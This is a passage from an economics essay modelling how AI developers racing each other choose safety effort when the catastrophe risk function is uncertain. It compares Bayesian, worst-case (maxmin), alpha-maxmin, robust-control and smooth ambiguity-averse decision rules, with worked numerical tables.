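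The overall chance of disaster rises only from 25 to 26 percent, but the new figure is an average of 6 percent in the mild case and 45 percent in the dangerous one.

### Why uncertainty lowers effort

The developers' effort may drop partly because they face less danger. The chance of survival falls less and less steeply as D rises, so spreading D out around 1 makes disaster less likely on average. At an effort of 0.37, the chance of disaster would be 28 percent with a known D of 1, compared with 26 percent averaged over the two candidates.

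Comparing them with developers who know that D is 0.895 removes this effect, because that value also gives a 26 percent chance of disaster at an effort of 0.37. Those developers would choose an effort of 0.39, so roughly half of the drop from 0.42 to 0.37 remains when the chance of disaster is the same.

The proof is short. In the worked model, the slope of the survival curve is

q′ = −a q log q,

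which depends on D only through q. The function −q log q is concave: it is zero at q = 0 and q = 1 and bulges upward in between. The average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average (this is Jensen's inequality). So when the candidates differ only in D, their average slope is lower than the slope of a known risk function with the same a and the same average survival probability. At the effort where uncertain developers settle, developers with the known function would face the same cost of extra effort and get more survival for it, and so they would go further.

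Whether uncertainty raises or lowers effort depends on the effort level at which uncertain and known risk are set to give the same chance of disaster. The proof matches them at the effort that uncertain developers choose. If they are matched at zero effort instead, the two candidates average to a 51 percent chance of disaster, the same as a known D of 0.71, and developers who knew D to be 0.71 would choose an effort of 0.34. By this comparison uncertainty raises effort, because the average curve falls more slowly than the known one as effort increases. Surveying experts only about the risk without precautions would not settle which comparison is relevant.

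The result also depends on D multiplying the hazard. Suppose the probability of disaster is instead d(1 − s), the linear form common in race models, with d unknown. The average probability is then the average of d, multiplied by (1 − s), so developers need only the average of d, and its spread has no effect. The spread also has no effect if the unknown is a risk that no safety work can reduce, and it doesn't matter whether the comparison holds the chance of disaster fixed at zero effort or at some other level.

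Other forms reverse the result. If each unit of effort reduced the odds of disaster (the ratio of its probability to that of survival) by a fixed amount, starting from an unknown level, the slope would be proportional to q². This function is convex, so uncertainty would raise effort even with the match at the chosen effort. There is no obvious reason why AI risk would work like this, but there isn't much evidence for the exponential form either. A modeller who picks a curve for convenience therefore also determines whether uncertainty affects effort in the model.

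Survival weighting can also favour more care. Suppose D is known to be 1, but productivity is either 3 or 0, with equal odds, so that safety work either helps a lot or does nothing. Developers choose an effort of 0.32, compared with 0.26 if they weighted the two relative slopes equally. Survival is more likely in the case where safety work helps, so that case gets more weight.

### Survival as evidence

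By Bayes' rule, the weight wᵢ is also the probability that a developer would assign to candidate i after its AI had turned out to be safe. A Bayesian developer choosing its effort in advance therefore uses the beliefs it will hold if it survives, because only survivors get the prizes. It still estimates the chance of disaster from its original probabilities.

If developers race again, they start the next round with those beliefs. Suppose that each round produces a new system with the same unknown D, and that both developers consider only the current round. As long as nothing goes wrong, the example continues like this:

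| Round | Belief that D = 1.8 | Effort | Chance of disaster as developers see it | Chance of disaster if D is 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.37 | 26% | 45% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.29 | 24% | 52% |
| 3 | 23% | 0.20 | 23% | 63% |

The developers think the risk per round is slowly falling. If the technology is actually the dangerous kind, each round is riskier than the last, because they respond to their good luck by cutting safety effort.

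The developers' inference is statistically sound, since D really is 0.2 in about 89 percent of the histories that get through three rounds. But they cannot tell whether they are in one of the remaining 11 percent. Developers who valued future rounds would take more care throughout, since a disaster would deprive them of those rounds too, but they would still grow more optimistic with each success.

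### Learning by waiting

In this example, developers learn only by running the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that developers can learn by waiting. In their model, a new technology may or may not lead to a disaster, and if it does, the disaster arrives at rate λ. As long as no disaster has occurred, the believed probability μ that one is coming falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). This rate doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. They justify this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption.

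In their numerical example, society starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average if it is coming. Their formula implies that this belief falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. Since a sector that has switched to the new technology may be unable to switch back, it is best to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because it can do more damage as its capabilities grow, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits are far in the future. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too fast.

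Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence accumulates without anyone using the technology, which Gans calls lab learning. (Gans is not the Gan who wrote the papers on racing labs.) Gans considers the opposite case, where harm is discovered only through use, with a probability equal to the share of the economy that has adopted it.

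Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also causes damage of 4 in each. The second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. A planner who couldn't learn anything would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below 25 percent. If adoption is reversible and use reveals the harm, the planner should adopt fully up to a probability of about 39 percent. Between 25 and 39 percent, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful.

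If adoption is irreversible, learning from use moderates both optimists and pessimists. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 20 percent would adopt about 69 percent of the way instead of fully, and one at 27 percent would adopt about 45 percent of the way instead of not at all. (These figures come from solving Gans's payoffs directly, because some of the formulas in the January 2024 manuscript contain algebra slips.)

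Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when the system behaves the same way in the world as in the lab, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to it, as students may do with AI that writes their essays. But the case for learning by use depends on someone being around to act on bad news. Gans is considering harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society can notice and respond to. In the worked model, the only clear sign that D is high is the disaster itself, so deployment can give developers evidence that D is low but can't warn them in time if it is high.

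Smaller accidents could fill that gap. If a near miss convinced both developers in the worked model that D was 1.8, they would raise their effort from 0.37 to 0.54. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, however, predicts that such warning shots will not slow the race because the winner still takes everything. That conclusion is less convincing where players also choose how careful to be.

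A limited release can also reveal harm at lower risk. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), the first few users add the most to the chance of learning something, so developers who are worried enough test on a small group first. The paper's example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. A limited release works for harms that would show up among a few users and that the developer can stop by withdrawing the product.

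### What a rival does to the value of waiting

Waiting can also make the technology safer, which is different from finding out how safe it already is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gain technical knowledge over time. A state can deploy now or wait until it understands the technology well enough to deploy it with less risk. Both states know the probability of disaster at every stage, so their beliefs about the risk function never change.

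When enmity is moderate, or when the trailing state has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, that state holds off unless it catches up. But a capable trailing state facing a bitter enemy will gamble on an unsafe version. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the state can compete without cutting corners. Stafford and colleagues also find that partial safety improvements can backfire, because making the riskiest version of a technology somewhat safer may tempt states that were avoiding it to use it.

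The standard advice for a single investor is that uncertainty is a reason to wait before doing anything irreversible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that waiting has effectively no value in an AI race because it gives no protection from a shared catastrophe. This seems too strong as a general claim about races. The same paper cites earlier work by the economist Helen Weeds, who found that enough technological risk can lead both rivals to hold back.

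The worked model gives an idea of how much waiting could be worth. In the case where D is 0.2 or 1.8, one developer might learn which before it chooses, while its rival stays uninformed and keeps to an effort of 0.37. Knowing D would raise the first developer's expected payoff from 0.37 to 0.40, and it would give up at most about 15 percent of its speed to get this information.

If both developers paused for the same time and learned D together, neither would fall behind. They would then choose an effort of 0.05 in the mild case and 0.54 in the dangerous one. The average effort would be 0.29, below the 0.37 they choose when uncertain, but the average chance of disaster would also fall, from 26 to 23 percent, because more of the effort would go to the dangerous case, where it does the most good. Average safety effort is therefore a poor measure of whether research into the risk function has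 helped.

Gan adds that delay isn't always safer, even without a rival. If most of the danger comes from running existing systems, and safety knowledge grows too slowly, a longer delay mainly prolongs exposure to that danger. Where waiting does help, Gan finds that sharing discoveries can remove the disadvantage of waiting. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would choose together. This is a limiting case, since labs publish with a lag and leave out some research.

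### When developers disagree

So far both developers have held the same beliefs. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts pointed out in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019) that teams may have different and possibly biased views of the risk, and that those with a low estimate may skip safety measures more often. The worked model can quantify this effect.

Suppose one developer is sure that D = 0.5 and the other is sure that D = 1.5, again with a = 3 and b = 0. Each knows the other's belief but keeps its own. The optimist chooses an effort of about 0.30 and the pessimist about 0.47. The optimist is faster and wins about 57 percent of the time.

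When an optimist races a pessimist, each chooses a level of care slightly closer to the other's than it would against a rival who shared its beliefs. Two optimists would each choose 0.26, and two pessimists 0.50. The optimist takes more care against a slow rival because it is already ahead, so extra speed adds less to its chance of winning. The pessimist takes less care because it is behind and has more to gain from speed.

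If the true D is 1, halfway between the two beliefs, the chance of disaster is 28 percent, compared with 25 percent if both developers knew the truth. The chance is higher because optimism lowers effort by more than an equal amount of pessimism raises it, and because the optimist wins more often. The first reason matters more here, since the chance of disaster would still be about 27 percent if their efforts were unchanged but each developer won half the time. The second would matter more in a more decisive race.

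The optimist's advantage is a mild form of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named in 2016. The curse arises when any one of several parties can take a step that affects everyone. Even if each party judges the step honestly, the one with the most favourable estimate decides, and that estimate is the most likely to be too favourable. For example, if five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe to release, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 67 percent. The curse is milder in the worked model because the optimist doesn't decide the outcome alone, and the pessimist still wins 43 percent of the time.

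*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also applies the term to its players who rush to deploy because each trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, though at least one of them must be wrong.

Disagreement about D can create this incentive even if neither developer thinks it is more competent. In the example, the pessimist puts the chance of disaster at 30 percent if it wins and 46 percent if the optimist wins. The optimist puts the same two chances at 11 and 18 percent. It agrees that its own system is less safe, but thinks the extra safety isn't worth the lost speed. When b is 0, neither developer gets anything from losing, so the rival's safety doesn't affect either one's choice. When b is positive, the pessimist has an added reason to hurry, because losing to a careless rival is worth less than losing to a careful one. At b = 0.5, this lowers the pessimist's effort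 only slightly.

All this assumes that neither developer learns from the other's choice. If they had started with the same beliefs and seen different evidence, the pessimist's caution would be a sign of danger, and the optimist should take more care. But the specialists and superforecasters in the tournament that Karger and colleagues studied still disagreed after four months of argument, so beliefs about AI risk may not converge easily.

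### Taxing an optimist

Economists' usual remedy for harm to others is to make whoever causes it pay. Guerreiro and colleagues model a single developer, with no race. If the developer and the regulator in their model agree about the risk, a tax equal to the realised damage leads the developer to test and release exactly as the regulator would want.

A tax on damage fails if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a product would do damage of 100 and the tax equals the damage. If the regulator thinks the probability of damage is 10 percent, it expects the developer to treat the tax as a cost of 10, but a developer who thinks the probability is 1 percent treats it as a cost of 1. A developer that is certain its product is harmless ignores the tax, however high it is. In the worst disasters, the damage would also exceed what a company can pay, and Guerreiro and colleagues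 find that this undermines damage taxes even when everyone agrees about the risk.

The regulator could instead tax developers in advance, based on its own estimate of the damage and adjusted for each developer's beliefs. The correct tax is higher for a more optimistic developer. But the regulator can't observe those beliefs, and a developer that has to report them would pretend to be pessimistic to lower its tax.

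Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend controlling the release directly. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator limits the developer to a test of a certain size, then uses the results to approve or block a full release. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because the limit binds every developer that would otherwise have exceeded it.

If a release is irreversible, testing has no value in their model, and the regulator permits or forbids the release according to its own estimate of the harm. The policy is optimal only by that estimate, because the model uses the regulator's beliefs to measure welfare. If the regulator forbids the release and the developer's optimism turns out to be right, the regulator will have blocked a product that should have gone ahead.

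## Developers who plan for the worst case

A developer that can't defend any probabilities for the candidate risk functions might instead judge each level of effort by its outcome under the least favourable candidate, and choose the level with the best such outcome. Economists call these maxmin preferences. In the worked model, they make developers more careful when the danger level is unknown, but can lead them to do no safety work when they don't know how productive that work is.

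### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, gave the rule its standard form. The value of a choice f is

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[u(f)],

where C is the set of probability distributions that the person considers possible, u measures how good each outcome is, and E_P is the expected value if P is the true distribution. If C contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility.

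The rule matches the choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urn. In the worst case, a bet on red wins with probability 1/3 and a bet on black with probability 0, so red is better. A bet on red or yellow wins with probability 1/3 in the worst case, while the probability for black or yellow stays at 2/3, so black or yellow is better.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the formula from axioms about choice. Most are standard, but Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken one and add another. In standard theory, someone who prefers f to g should also prefer a coin toss between f and some third option to a coin toss between g and that same option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if the third option has no ambiguity, because an ambiguous one might act as a hedge. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or on yellow wins with probability 1/3, however many of the 60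 balls are black. The added axiom, uncertainty aversion, says that mixing two equally good options never makes a person worse off. Anyone who obeys all the axioms acts as if they applied the formula to some set C, and their choices determine which set, unless they are indifferent between all options.

The rule is older than its axioms. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 that someone without a known prior should minimise the largest expected loss, which is the same rule with losses in place of gains. (It differs from minimax regret, which compares each choice with the best one in hindsight.)

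### When everyone has the same candidates

To apply the rule to a race, suppose both developers consider the same set of risk functions possible. Each judges its effort by the lowest expected payoff it would get under any of those functions. In equilibrium, neither developer can raise its lowest payoff by changing only its own effort. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (Crespi, Radi and Rocca, 2020) studies games of this kind and shows that they can be solved like ordinary games once the worst-case payoffs are known.

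In the worked model, a lower probability of survival is bad for a developer whether it wins or loses. If one candidate risk function gives the lowest survival probability at every level of effort, it is the worst case whatever the developers do, so they act as if they knew it was true. In the examples here, where the loser's stake b is 0, the worst case is the highest D when only the danger level D is unknown, and the lowest a when only productivity a is unknown.

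| What developers consider possible | Effort if they knew the midpoint | Worst case | Effort when planning for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| D from 0.2 to 1.8, with a = 3 | 0.42 | D = 1.8 | 0.54 |
| a from 0.5 to 3, with D = 1 | 0.41 | a = 0.5 | 0 |
| a from 3 to 6, with D = 1 | 0.38 | a = 3 | 0.42 |
| D from 0.2 to 1.8 and a from 0.5 to 3 | 0.41 | D = 1.8, a = 0.5 | 0.34 |

When the danger level is unknown, developers who plan for the worst case prepare for a technology where each unit of effort removes a lot of hazard, so they make more effort. A Bayesian who gave D = 0.2 and D = 1.8 equal odds would choose an effort of only 0.37, so worst-case planning raises effort relative to the midpoint, while Bayesian averaging over the same candidates lowers it.

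When the productivity of safety work could be as low as 0.5, developers who plan for the worst case make no safety effort, because at that productivity it would achieve too little to be worth losing any speed. The chance of disaster is then 63 percent. If productivity is actually 3, developers who knew this would have reduced the chance to 25 percent. A Bayesian developer who considered 0.5 and 3 equally likely would choose an effort of 0.36.

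When a ranges from 3 to 6, the same pessimism raises effort, because developers who plan for a = 3 expect more hazard to remain after a modest effort than they would at a = 6. In this model with D = 1, effort is highest when a is about 2.4, and pessimism lowers effort only if the value developers plan for is well below that.

Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013), in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, find a similar contrast in medicine, where ambiguity aversion makes a decision maker more inclined to treat a patient when the diagnosis is ambiguous but less inclined when the treatment's effects are ambiguous. An unknown danger level is like an uncertain diagnosis, and unknown productivity is like a treatment that may not work. The parallel doesn't extend to the range from 3 to 6, because their decision maker chooses only whether to treat, whereas a developer also chooses how much to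 do.

Planning for the worst case would discourage racing in some published models and encourage it in others. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, firms that thought the effective hazard could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2 would act on 1.2, which rules out racing at every opportunity. If they acted on the midpoint, 0.75, they could either race or pace. By contrast, labs in Gan's three-lab calibration would race at the maximum speed if they couldn't exclude the possibility that safety research is only three quarters as productive as in the main case.

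### Shared pessimism can pay

Planning for the worst case can raise both developers' expected payoffs if they both do it, though a developer who does it alone lowers its own. If D is really 1, developers who know this each have an expected payoff of 0.38. If both plan for D = 1.8 instead, each has a true expected payoff of 0.41, because they give up the same amount of speed, which leaves their chances of winning unchanged, and the winner's AI is safer.

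Either developer could do slightly better by dropping its pessimism. If it knew that D was 1 and its rival stayed at 0.54, it would lower its own effort to 0.44 and raise its payoff by about 0.01. Crespi and colleagues prove more generally that an equilibrium of worst-case players is also an approximate equilibrium of the game without uncertainty. In that game, no player could gain more by switching than the largest loss that uncertainty causes any player, holding the others' actions fixed. They also point out that uncertainty can leave the players better off.

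Pessimism hurts both developers when the productivity of safety work, a, is unknown and they make no effort. If a is really 3, each has an expected payoff of 0.18 instead of 0.38. A developer who knew the true value could raise its own payoff to 0.28 by making an effort of 0.37 against a rival who made none, so a developer could gain a lot by funding research into how well safety work performs.

Developers may have different sets of candidates. Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, let each player have its own set and judge its actions by its own most pessimistic beliefs. Suppose one developer is sure that D = 1, while the other thinks D could be as high as 1.8. They choose efforts of 0.44 and 0.52, and the confident developer wins 54 percent of the time. The less careful system is built more often, as with the optimist and the pessimist in the Bayesian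 race.

### When the worst case depends on effort

So far, the same candidate has been the worst at every level of effort, but the worst candidate depends on effort if the survival curves cross. Suppose the developers consider two possibilities. The technology may be very dangerous but respond well to safety work (D = 1.8 and a = 3), or it may be less dangerous but respond less to safety work (D = 1 and a = 0.5). With no effort, the first is worse, with an 83 percent chance of disaster against 63 percent for the second. At an effort of 0.4, the second is worse, with 56 percent against 42 percent. The curves cross at an effort of about 0.235, where the chance of disaster is 59 percent for both.

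Developers who knew that the technology was responsive would choose 0.54, and developers who knew that it was stubborn would choose 0. Maxmin developers choose 0.235, where the curves cross. If one of them adds a percentage point of effort, its worst case is the stubborn technology, and its survival probability rises by only 0.44 percent while its chance of winning falls by 0.65 percent. If it removes a percentage point, its worst case is the responsive technology, and its survival probability falls by 2.7 percent while its chance of winning rises by only 0.65 percent, so neither change is worthwhile.

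The gap between 0.44 and 2.7 is so wide that moderate changes in the incentive to race have no effect. With more developers, the proportional loss from a percentage point of effort rises from 0.65 percent towards 1.31 percent but never reaches 2.7, so effort stays at 0.235 regardless of the number of rivals. Developers who knew the technology was responsive would reduce their effort from 0.54 to 0.44 if the number of developers rose from two to five.

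Effort does depend on the candidates themselves, but greater danger doesn't always increase it. If the responsive technology becomes more dangerous, with D = 2.2, the crossing moves to 0.32 and effort rises with it. If the stubborn technology becomes more dangerous, with D = 1.2, the crossing moves down to 0.16 and effort falls. The stubborn technology then becomes the worst case at a lower level of effort, and developers see no point in going further because more effort would hardly reduce the danger.

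Crossing curves matter only if developers think danger and productivity go together in this way. If they consider every combination of D from 0.2 to 1.8 and a from 0.5 to 3, the highest danger with the lowest productivity is worst at every positive level of effort, so the worst case never switches. A modeller who gives each unknown its own range, without asking which combinations are plausible, will therefore miss this effect.

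Worst-case reasoning can also change the number of equilibria. Crespi and colleagues give an example with two identical firms that choose how much to produce. Without uncertainty, there is one equilibrium, in which both produce the same amount. If the firms instead face a simple set of possible payoffs, there are several equilibria, including some in which they produce different amounts.

### Learning from a safe outcome

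Bayesian developers in the repeated race cut their effort after each safe round, but maxmin developers may not respond to safe rounds at all. In the worked example, their set of beliefs includes certainty that D = 1.8, and Bayes' rule never changes a belief that is certain. If they update every belief in the set and discard none, their worst case is still D = 1.8 after any number of safe rounds, and their effort stays at 0.54.

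Developers could also use the evidence to shrink the set. Players in Kajii and Ui's model update each of their priors by Bayes' rule and may then keep only some of the updated priors. An extreme version keeps only the beliefs that made the observed outcome most likely. After a single safe round, that leaves only D = 0.2, and effort falls from 0.54 to 0.05. A more moderate version would discard a candidate only if a long run of safe outcomes would be sufficiently unlikely under it, but developers would have to choose that threshold themselves, because the maxmin rule doesn't supply one.

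Maxmin developers also value research strangely. A Bayesian developer would give up as much as 15 percent of its speed to learn whether D was 0.2 or 1.8, but a maxmin developer would give up nothing. Its guaranteed payoff is what it gets if D is 1.8, and learning that D was 1.8 would not change its plan. Learning that D was 0.2 would help it, but the maxmin rule counts only the worst case. Information has some value when the survival curves cross, although in the example with the responsive and stubborn technologies, learning which one is real would raise a developer's guaranteed payoff by only about 0.003 of the prize.

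Al-Najjar and Weinstein make a stronger version of this criticism in *The ambiguity aversion literature*. They argue that economists who treat Ellsberg's bettors as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision. The maxmin developer in this example doesn't avoid information, but it won't pay anything for it, which would be a serious flaw if a company used the maxmin rule to decide how much to spend on measuring risk.

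### Mixing the worst and the best

A less extreme rule, called alpha-maxmin, gives some weight to the best case as well:

V = α × (lowest expected payoff) + (1 − α) × (highest expected payoff).

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. When α = 1, developers follow the maxmin rule, and when α = 0, they plan entirely for the best case. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) traces the idea to the economist Leonid Hurwicz (1951) and to Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz (1972). The paper also describes a person as two selves who each pick a probability distribution from the set, and it averages their picks with weights α and 1 − α. The result is alpha-maxmin if the first self looks for the lowest payoff and the second looks for the highest.

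| Pessimism α | Effort, D from 0.2 to 1.8 | Effort, a from 0.5 to 3 | Effort, a from 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Known midpoint | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Optimism reverses each of the earlier results. Ambiguity about the danger level raises effort above the midpoint figure only if α is greater than about 0.61. Below that, ambiguity lowers effort, and a pure optimist makes almost no effort. When productivity could be as low as 0.5, putting a weight of 10 percent on the best case raises effort from 0 to 0.19, because safety work is so valuable in that case.

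In these examples, the same candidate is always the worst and the same one always the best, so an alpha-maxmin developer makes the same choice as a Bayesian who gives the worst candidate probability α and the best one probability 1 − α. This is why α = 0.5 gives an effort of 0.37 for the danger range, the same as equal odds did. An observer who saw only the effort could not tell whether the developer was averse to ambiguity or believed that the dangerous case was likely.

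The economists Alain Chateauneuf, Jürgen Eichberger and Simon Grant introduced neo-additive preferences in 2007, which add a best estimate to the mixture. A person gives weight 1 − δ to the expected payoff under that estimate and weight δ to an alpha-maxmin mixture of extremes, so δ measures how little they trust the estimate. Suppose the best estimate is D = 1, δ is 0.5, and the extremes are the candidates D = 0.2 and D = 1.8. A pessimist chooses an effort of 0.48 and an optimist 0.28, compared with 0.42 for someone who fully trusts the estimate.

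In the original version, however, the extremes are the best and worst final outcomes, not the best and worst risk functions. In the race, these are a safe win and a disaster, with values of 1 and 0. Effort doesn't change these extremes as long as the developer keeps some speed and some risk remains. It affects only the part of the formula that uses the best estimate, so the developer chooses 0.42 regardless of how pessimistic it is or how little it trusts that estimate. Whether this kind of ambiguity affects safety effort therefore depends on which extremes the model uses.

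### Who chooses the set?

A maxmin developer considers only the candidate risk functions that are the worst for some action. Crespi and colleagues call these the worst-case frontier. Two games with the same frontier have the same equilibria, even if their sets of candidates otherwise differ. For example, a developer whose range for the danger D is 0.2 to 1.8 would not change its effort if it learned that D was at least 1.7.

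The drawback is that a single extreme candidate can determine the outcome. If developers add the possibility that D = 10, at which an AI built without precautions would be safe about once in 22,000 attempts, their effort rises from 0.54 to 0.81. A Bayesian who gave this candidate a probability of 1 percent and divided the rest equally between D = 0.2 and D = 1.8 would still choose 0.37. Smaller disagreements about which candidates to include also matter. Developers who exclude any candidate with more than a 70 percent chance of disaster at zero effort choose 0.46, while those who allow up to 99 percent choose 0.70. Raising the lowest admissible value of productivity from 0.5 to 1 raises effort from 0 to 0.31.

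The set need not include everything conceivable. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, C is whatever set accounts for a person's choices, and it may be small because the person has good information or because ambiguity doesn't bother them much. This answers the charge that maxmin preferences are paranoid, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to put in the set, or help a modeller predict the developer's behaviour before seeing any of its choices.

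*Objective and Subjective Rationality* defends the maxmin rule differently. It is objectively rational to choose one option over another if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. That standard often gives no answer. For example, a developer that faces a rival at 0.54 and is unsure whether D is 0.2 or 1.8 can't use it to compare any two efforts between 0.13 and 0.54, because the lower one is better if D is 0.2 and the higher one is better if D is 1.8. The developer still has to choose, and the maxmin rule is a cautious way to do so that never contradicts the objective standard when that standard gives an answer. This is a reasonable argument for the rule once the set is fixed, but the choice of set is still open.

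A developer can also shrink the set towards its best estimate. Crespi and colleagues control this with a number from 0, where the developer has full confidence in the estimate, to 1, where it considers the whole set. At 0.5, the danger range from 0.2 to 1.8 becomes 0.6 to 1.4, and effort falls from 0.54 to 0.49. The productivity range from 0.5 to 3 becomes about 1.1 to 2.4, and effort rises from 0 to 0.34. The results keep their direction but become much less extreme, especially for productivity.

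The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent took a more flexible approach from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs systems to work even when the model behind them is somewhat wrong. Instead of excluding some candidates and treating the rest alike, a robust decision maker starts from baseline probabilities and looks for the least favourable alternative, with a penalty for moving away from the baseline. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a chapter on Hansen's website, sets out a version in which the value of an effort s is the minimum, over all alternative probabilities p, of

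Σ pᵢUᵢ(s) + ξ × (distance of p from the baseline).

Uᵢ(s) is the expected payoff under candidate i, and the distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The solution multiplies each baseline probability by exp(−Uᵢ/ξ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so candidates with low payoffs gain weight. The rule is Bayesian when the penalty ξ is very large and becomes maxmin as ξ approaches 0.

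When developers give D = 0.2 and D = 1.8 equal baseline odds, effort is 0.37 for a Bayesian, 0.39 at ξ = 1, 0.49 at ξ = 0.1 and 0.54 under maxmin, which has no penalty. The penalty also limits the influence of an extreme candidate. If developers again give D = 10 a baseline probability of 1 percent, effort rises from 0.49 to 0.53 at ξ = 0.1, compared with a rise from 0.54 to 0.81 under maxmin. D = 10 still has far more influence than a 1 percent probability would give it, because its tilted probability is 21 percent.

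The chapter warns that attending only to bad outcomes "can lead to extreme policies that perform poorly in more normal outcomes". It treats the tilted probabilities as a tool for finding a cautious choice, not as the decision maker's actual beliefs. Inspecting them shows where the choice is most sensitive to the baseline. In the first example, ξ = 0.1 raises the probability of D = 1.8 from 50 percent to 81 percent. A developer could keep the effort at 0.49 if it thinks a reasonable colleague might believe the 81 percent figure, but it has a reason to raise the penalty if it finds that figure implausible.

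Robust control can also handle the possibility that the survival curve may have the wrong shape altogether, which no range for D or a would cover. The chapter treats this as a separate problem, misspecification, and applies a similar penalty to departures from each model's predictions. But the theory doesn't supply the baseline, and its axioms don't determine how to measure distance from it. A developer with no defensible weights for the candidates still has to start from some, although the penalty makes its decision depend on them less than a Bayesian's would.

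## Developers with a moderate aversion to ambiguity

A developer with smooth ambiguity preferences falls between a Bayesian developer, who averages the candidate risk functions, and a maxmin developer, who looks only at the worst one. This developer considers every candidate but gives extra weight to the unfavourable ones, and a single number can measure how much extra. Economists have used the same preferences to study how much people pay to prevent accidents. They reach different conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about how effort changes the ambiguity.

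### Separating beliefs from attitudes

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed the formula

V = p₁φ(U₁) + p₂φ(U₂) + …,

where Uᵢ is the expected payoff if candidate i is true, pᵢ is the probability that the person gives to candidate i, and φ is an increasing function. The probabilities describe beliefs, and the shape of φ describes the attitude to not knowing which candidate is true. If φ is a straight line, the person is a Bayesian. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as U rises, the person dislikes any spread in the expected payoffs that leaves their average unchanged.

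A maxmin developer's set of candidate risk functions reflects both information and caution, and the two can't be separated. With smooth preferences, a modeller can make developers more averse to ambiguity while holding their beliefs fixed. In a 2003 draft of their paper on smooth preferences, Klibanoff and colleagues show that as this aversion grows without limit, the smooth rule approaches maxmin over all the candidates with a positive probability.

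The draft's first example is a manager who hears different probabilities of success from different experts. The manager might think there is a 20 percent chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but consider that estimate much less reliable than a 20 percent chance in a lottery, and so want to be more cautious about it. A developer who has read the surveys of AI researchers is in a similar position.

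The theory derives pᵢ and φ from a person's choices among bets on which candidate is true. Klibanoff and colleagues acknowledge that nobody may be able to settle such bets, and suggest replacing them with bets on events that people can check, such as which expert turns out to be best informed. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the same formula from choices among ordinary bets. They focus especially on people who believe that enough data would reveal the true probabilities. That belief is hard to hold about AI catastrophe because a single race produces at most one disaster. The probabilities in this section are therefore a developer's own judgements, and no observer could easily infer them.

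### How aversion changes effort in the race

The worked model needs a specific φ. A convenient choice is

φ(U) = U^(1−η) / (1−η),

or log U when η = 1. The number η is the degree of relative ambiguity aversion. To get a sense of the scale, suppose that survival has a probability of 94 percent under one candidate and 60 percent under another, with equal odds, for an average of 77 percent. A developer with η = 1 would consider this as good as a known 75 percent, and one with η = 5 would consider it as good as a known 69 percent.

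Let the loser's stake b be 0. A developer's expected payoff under candidate i is then its chance of winning times qᵢ(s), and the chance of winning is the same under every candidate. Working through the same steps as before, the equilibrium condition is

w₁(q₁′/q₁) + w₂(q₂′/q₂) + … = 1 / (2(1 − s)), where wᵢ is proportional to pᵢqᵢ^(1−η).

When η = 0, these are the Bayesian's survival weights, which play down dangerous candidates because a developer seldom collects a prize under them. Ambiguity aversion pushes the other way. At η = 1 the two effects cancel and each candidate counts according to its prior probability. Above 1, dangerous candidates count for more than their prior. (If b is positive, the weights in a symmetric equilibrium stay the same, and only the incentive to race changes.)

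The table gives equilibrium effort when two candidates have equal odds. A negative η describes a developer who likes ambiguity.

| Aversion η | Effort if D is 0.2 or 1.8 (a = 3) | Effort if a is 0.5 or 3 (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 0 (Bayesian) | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Limit (maxmin) | 0.54 | 0 |

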